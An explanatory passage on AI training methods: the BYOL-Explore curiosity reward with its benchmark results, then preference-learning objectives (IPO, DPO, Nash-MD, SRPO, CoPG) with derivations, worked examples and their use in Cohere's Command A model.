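3. When an observation arrives, a slow copy of the encoder turns it into a target vector. The error is the squared distance between guess and target after scaling both to length one: 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles.
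4. The errors of all earlier predictions of that observation add up to the raw reward for reaching it.
5. The agent divides this by a running standard deviation, subtracts a running average and sets negative results to zero. With an average of 1.5, scaled errors of 0.5, 1 and 3 become rewards of 0, 0 and 1.5.
6. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy on the task's own reward plus a small multiple of this one.

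The same prediction error also trains the encoder and the predictor. Once they have learned a part of the world, the agent no longer gets a reward there, so it has an incentive to explore elsewhere.

The team tested the method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest and on DM-HARD-8, eight 3D tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach an apple. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress on DM-HARD-8. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the human level, capped at 100 for each task. The scores come from the best point in training and are averaged over three runs. Random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) are earlier methods that also reward prediction error.

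| Method | Atari score | Games above human | DM-HARD-8 score | Tasks above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 8 of 10 | 69.9 | 4 of 8 |
| BYOL-Explore, one step ahead | 97.5 | 9 of 10 | 50.6 | 1 of 8 |
| BYOL-Explore, target never updated | 6.8 | 0 of 10 | 19.9 | 1 of 8 |
| RND | 78.3 | 6 of 10 | 14.4 | 1 of 8 |
| ICM | 57.4 | 4 of 10 | 12.4 | 0 of 8 |
| No curiosity reward | 63.4 | 5 of 10 | 7.1 | 0 of 8 |

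The advantage is much larger in the 3D tasks, where a single agent trained on all eight. It still scored 0 on one task and 1.9 on another, compared with human averages of 7.6 and 8.4. Looking several steps ahead helped in the 3D tasks but not on Atari, where the screen shows nearly everything the agent needs. Updating the target was essential in both settings.

The abstract of the BYOL-Explore paper reports superhuman performance on all ten Atari games, but this result comes from a variant that predicts one step ahead and trains on sequences twice as long. The main agent fell short of humans on Private Eye and Solaris. Without any game reward, BYOL-Explore visited more than 20 rooms on average in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 17 in the best published RND result.

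BYOL-Explore rewards an agent for prediction error, an approach that World Discovery Models had shown can leave an agent stuck watching noise. Guo and colleagues claim success only for tasks with fairly deterministic dynamics and leave highly random games such as NetHack to future work. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) places rewards for surprise, including prediction error, and rewards for novelty on one mathematical spectrum, and cites evidence that novelty better explains how people explore.

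## Learning from human preferences at DeepMind and Cohere

Unlike a BYOL-Explore agent, which generates its own reward, a language model has to learn from people's choices between answers. In the IPO paper, Azar and colleagues analyzed how RLHF and DPO use these choices, found a weakness in DPO and proposed a replacement.

### One objective for RLHF and DPO

They started from a general objective, ΨPO, that covers both methods. For a given prompt, it is to maximise

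average of Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) − τ KL(π, π₀)

The response y comes from the policy π, and y′ comes from μ, the policy that generated the responses people compared. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function.

RLHF is the case Ψ(q) = log( q/(1−q) ), the logarithm of the odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the odds that y beats y′ are exp( r(y) − r(y′) ), so Ψ turns the preference probability back into a difference of scores. Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. The objective therefore reduces to the RLHF objective, score minus KL penalty. DPO has the same optimal policy, so this case covers it too.

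In this form of the objective, raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to Ψ, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100%, Ψ is infinite, so if y wins every comparison with y′, the optimal policy never produces y′, however large the KL penalty's weight τ is.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but people in a small sample will often all agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer response y, three people chosen at random will all choose it about half the time. With a single judgement per pair, every observed preference is 0 or 1. DPO can therefore treat a chance result as a certainty and ignore the reference policy.

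In theory, RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, yet it has worked well in practice. Azar and colleagues suggest that the reward model is the reason, though they did not test this. A reward model would need infinite scores to match a unanimous preference exactly. In practice its scores stay moderate, partly because developers regularise it, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though stopping training early can restore some of it.

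### Identity Preference Optimisation

They remedy this by choosing a bounded Ψ. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so the objective is the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one from μ, minus the KL penalty. IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

One could optimise this with RL, using the win probability as the reward, but that would bring back the cost of a reward model. Azar and colleagues instead derived a loss that works directly on recorded comparisons. The derivation has three steps:

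1. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a response from μ. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp( w(y)/τ ). Taking logarithms and comparing two responses gives h(y, y′) = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / τ, where h(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π(y′) ) − log( π₀(y)/π₀(y′) ) measures how far training has moved the log-odds between them.
2. Nobody knows w, but a single comparison can stand in for it: the target for h(y, y′) becomes 1/τ if y won and 0 if it lost. For pairs drawn independently from μ, this changes the average squared error only by a constant.
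3. Each comparison counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first the target is 1/τ, and with the loser first it is 0. Since swapping the order only flips the sign of h, the same number is pulled towards both 1/τ and 0, and least squares settles halfway.

For a winner y₁ and a loser y₂, the result is

IPO loss = ( h(y₁, y₂) − 1/(2τ) )²

DPO's loss for the same pair is −log σ( τ h(y₁, y₂) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). It keeps falling as h grows, so training can always lower it by pushing the two responses further apart. IPO's loss is zero at h = 1/(2τ) and rises as h grows beyond that.

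Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy and μ each give them equal probability, and y₁ is always preferred to y₂. Each response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as an even chance of winning, so w(y₁) = 3/4 and w(y₂) = 1/4. IPO then gives y₁ probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. DPO gives y₁ probability 1 at any τ.

At the fork, 80% of viewers prefer the long path. With τ = 1, a robot trained with DPO takes that path 80% of the time, and one trained with IPO takes it 57% of the time. If only three people watched and all of them chose the long path, those rates would rise to 100% and 62%. IPO is steadier, but at the same τ it also responds much less to viewers' preferences, so it needs a smaller τ to have the same effect.

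Azar and colleagues prove that the exact loss, averaged over all pairs, has a single minimum if μ and the reference can produce the same set of responses. If μ never produces some of them, many policies can minimise the loss. Any real dataset leaves out nearly everything a language model could write, so this guarantee is weaker in practice.

### Tests on three and four actions

The paper's experiments are tiny. Each policy chooses among three or four actions and trains for 18,000 steps, and the team repeated every run with ten random seeds. In the first test, the data were three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy trained with DPO learned to always choose a at every τ they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large.

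In the second test, one action, c, had no recorded wins. The paper reports that DPO drove c's probability to zero at every τ, while with IPO the drop depended on τ. The printed dataset cannot be quite right, because it compares only a and b. Both losses depend only on the ratio of the two compared actions' probabilities, so neither could have changed c's probability.

In the third test, one of four actions beat each of the others 75% of the time. The other three formed a cycle, in which the first beat the second 99% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO picked the action that beat all the others, and DPO picked the first action in the cycle. This difference probably depends on how often each pair came up. If all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank actions by their total wins, and DPO should have picked the same action as IPO.

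The team did not train a language model, and left that to future work.

### IPO on language models

All six of Azar's co-authors on the IPO paper, with four others, wrote the first large follow-up, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). *Generalized Preference Optimization* showed that DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, differ only in the curve they apply to h: logistic for DPO, squared for IPO and hinge-shaped for SLiC. Any smooth curve of this kind behaves like IPO's as long as the policy is close to the reference, and the differences appear when h is large.

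Tang and colleagues compared six such losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the best win rates were similar. The squared loss reached its best at a penalty strength of about 1 and the logistic loss at about 10, as the theory predicts. In a second comparison, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the losses again performed roughly equally well, and tuning the penalty mattered more than choosing the loss. This is the best evidence against a large practical advantage for IPO. They note that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that DPO behaves reasonably well when preferences are not deterministic.

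They also identified a weakness that DPO and IPO share. The KL penalty in the original objective applies to responses the policy currently generates, but the DPO and IPO losses constrain the policy only on responses in the dataset. The two constraints agree near the reference policy but can differ further from it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had criticized IPO on similar grounds within months of its publication, because the loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not either probability itself. Halving both probabilities leaves h unchanged, and the lost probability may go to responses that nobody has compared.

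Two other papers from 2024 found further limits:

- *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked models of 7 and 35 billion parameters during training. When the gap in likelihood between better and worse answers grew too large, win rates could fall, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. IPO's fixed target therefore does not prevent over-optimisation by itself.
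- *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proved that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it the wrong way round. At τ = 1 the target is 0.5, so if the reference makes the worse answer more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as the better one, the trained model will still favour it. One could call this the penalty doing its job, but it means that τ has to suit the worst mistakes of the reference.

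The most direct recent comparison comes from Cohere, Azar's employer. *Command A* (2025), its technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model, states that IPO and DPO performed similarly in safety training, while SLiC struck a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

IPO has proved more useful as a tool for theory and as a component of other methods. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one version of its training method on IPO, on the grounds that bounded preferences cannot overwhelm the KL term. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study how the choice of training responses affects the final model, because IPO's solution has an explicit formula in which μ and the reference policy play separate roles.

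### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

That formula also shows a problem that IPO leaves unsolved. IPO maximises the chance of beating μ, so its answer depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. Munos and colleagues use an example with three responses in which the second beats the first, the third beats the second and the first beats the third, each by two to one. If 70% of the responses from μ are the first one and the rest are split evenly, IPO favours the second, even though the third beats it.

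Munos and colleagues, with Azar as fourth of seventeen authors, removed the fixed opponent. They trained a preference model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then looked for a policy that no other policy beats on average. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the cycle, this policy chooses each response a third of the time. A KL penalty for both players makes the equilibrium unique.

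Their algorithm, Nash-MD, improves the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. They proved that, for policies small enough to store in a table, the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. They also tested versions for neural networks on summarising Reddit posts. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same game as a starting point for its work on risk-sensitive preference learning.

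### Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization

Nash-MD needs fresh responses throughout training, which is expensive. At Cohere, Choi and colleagues, including Azar, looked for a method that works on a fixed dataset but does not depend on μ. Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) uses two policies. One, π, writes a draft y, and the other, π†, sees the draft and writes a revision y′. The objective is

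min over π, max over π†: average of P(y′ preferred to y) − τ KL(π†, π₀) + τ KL(π, π₀)

The reviser is trained to produce revisions that people prefer to the draft, and the writer is trained to produce drafts that leave little room for improvement. The KL terms keep both close to the reference model.

Min-max problems are usually hard to train, but here the best reviser has the same exponential form as before. Substituting it into the objective gives an equation that links the preference probability to the log-ratios of both policies, and a least-squares loss can enforce that equation on recorded comparisons. The same language model is used for both roles, writing a draft when given only the prompt and a revision when also given a draft. The part of the loss that trains the reviser is the IPO loss with one of the two compared responses added to the prompt. Training with that part alone came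 close to the best results.

An example with three responses shows how SRPO differs from IPO and DPO. Response C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time. If μ picks all three equally often, C has the highest average win rate, at 65% against 60% for A. If μ picks B 70% of the time, A's average rises to 81%, while C's rises only to 71%. With 10,000 comparisons from each version of μ, DPO and IPO switched from C to A, while SRPO chose C both times.

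Choi and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, using GPT-4 to judge its summaries against human-written ones. After five revisions, SRPO's summaries won 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more than DPO's. Revising did not help DPO or IPO, but neither had been trained to revise. On Reddit posts like those in training, the methods' win rates were closer.

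In a second test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and compared the methods on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The table shows SRPO's win rate, with GPT-4o as judge.

| SRPO against | No revision | Both after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |

With 500 prompts, 51.1% is too close to 50% to count as a win. SRPO's advantage is mostly in revising answers, which takes a second round of generation. Further revisions made the answers worse.

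### Contrastive Policy Gradient and averaged log-likelihoods

Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), introduced in a 2024 Cohere paper by Yannis Flet-Berliac, Azar and others, is for cases where each response has a score, for example from a reward model or from running a program's tests. Under the optimal policy, the score minus τ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) is the same for every response to a prompt. CoPG takes two or more responses and penalises the squared differences between their values of this quantity. When the preferred response in a pair scores exactly ½ higher than the other, this loss is the IPO loss up to a constant factor. According to Cohere, the responses can come from any source, and the method needs neither importance sampling (reweighting old data to match the current policy) nor a second network to estimate values.

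The other paper, by Nathan Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac, Azar and others, addresses response length. The log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, while IPO's target is the same for every pair. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so if all the change came from the winning answer, a 10-token answer would need a shift of 0.5 per token and a 500-token answer only 0.01. Averaging the log-likelihood over the tokens removes this difference, but the averaged loss no longer has exactly the solution derived above, which concerns the probability of whole responses. Choi and colleagues used averages for every method in their Llama 3.1 test and also cite a 2023 paper by other researchers for the idea. Length-normalised losses are also used outside Cohere. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of them, including a version of DPO.

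### What Cohere used in Command A

Cohere trained Command A with all of these methods except Nash-MD, and lists Azar as an author of its report on the model. The company first trained a general model to follow instructions, then trained separate expert models for different skills, merged them by averaging their weights, and trained the merged model further.

| Stage | Preference or RL method |
|---|---|
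| Instruction-following model | SRPO |
| Safety expert | IPO, with an equally weighted supervised loss |
| Code expert | CoPG |
| Maths and reasoning expert | CoPG |
| Multilingual expert | DPO |
| Polishing, on stored responses | SRPO with averaged log-likelihoods |
| Polishing, on new responses | CoPG |

For the instruction-following model, Cohere tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO and found that SRPO did best across its evaluations, but it gives no figures for the difference. Cohere trained the safety expert to refuse unsafe requests with a supervised loss, and used IPO mainly to keep the model helpful, with preference pairs that trained it to answer harmless requests. Cohere found preference training crucial for limiting unnecessary refusals but less efficient than supervised training at making the model safer.

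Cohere's training also still relied on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Cohere trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and used it to score new responses during the final RL stage and to choose many of the preferred and rejected answers for the last round of SRPO. Much of SRPO's data in that round therefore depended on the assumption, although SRPO does not make it itself.
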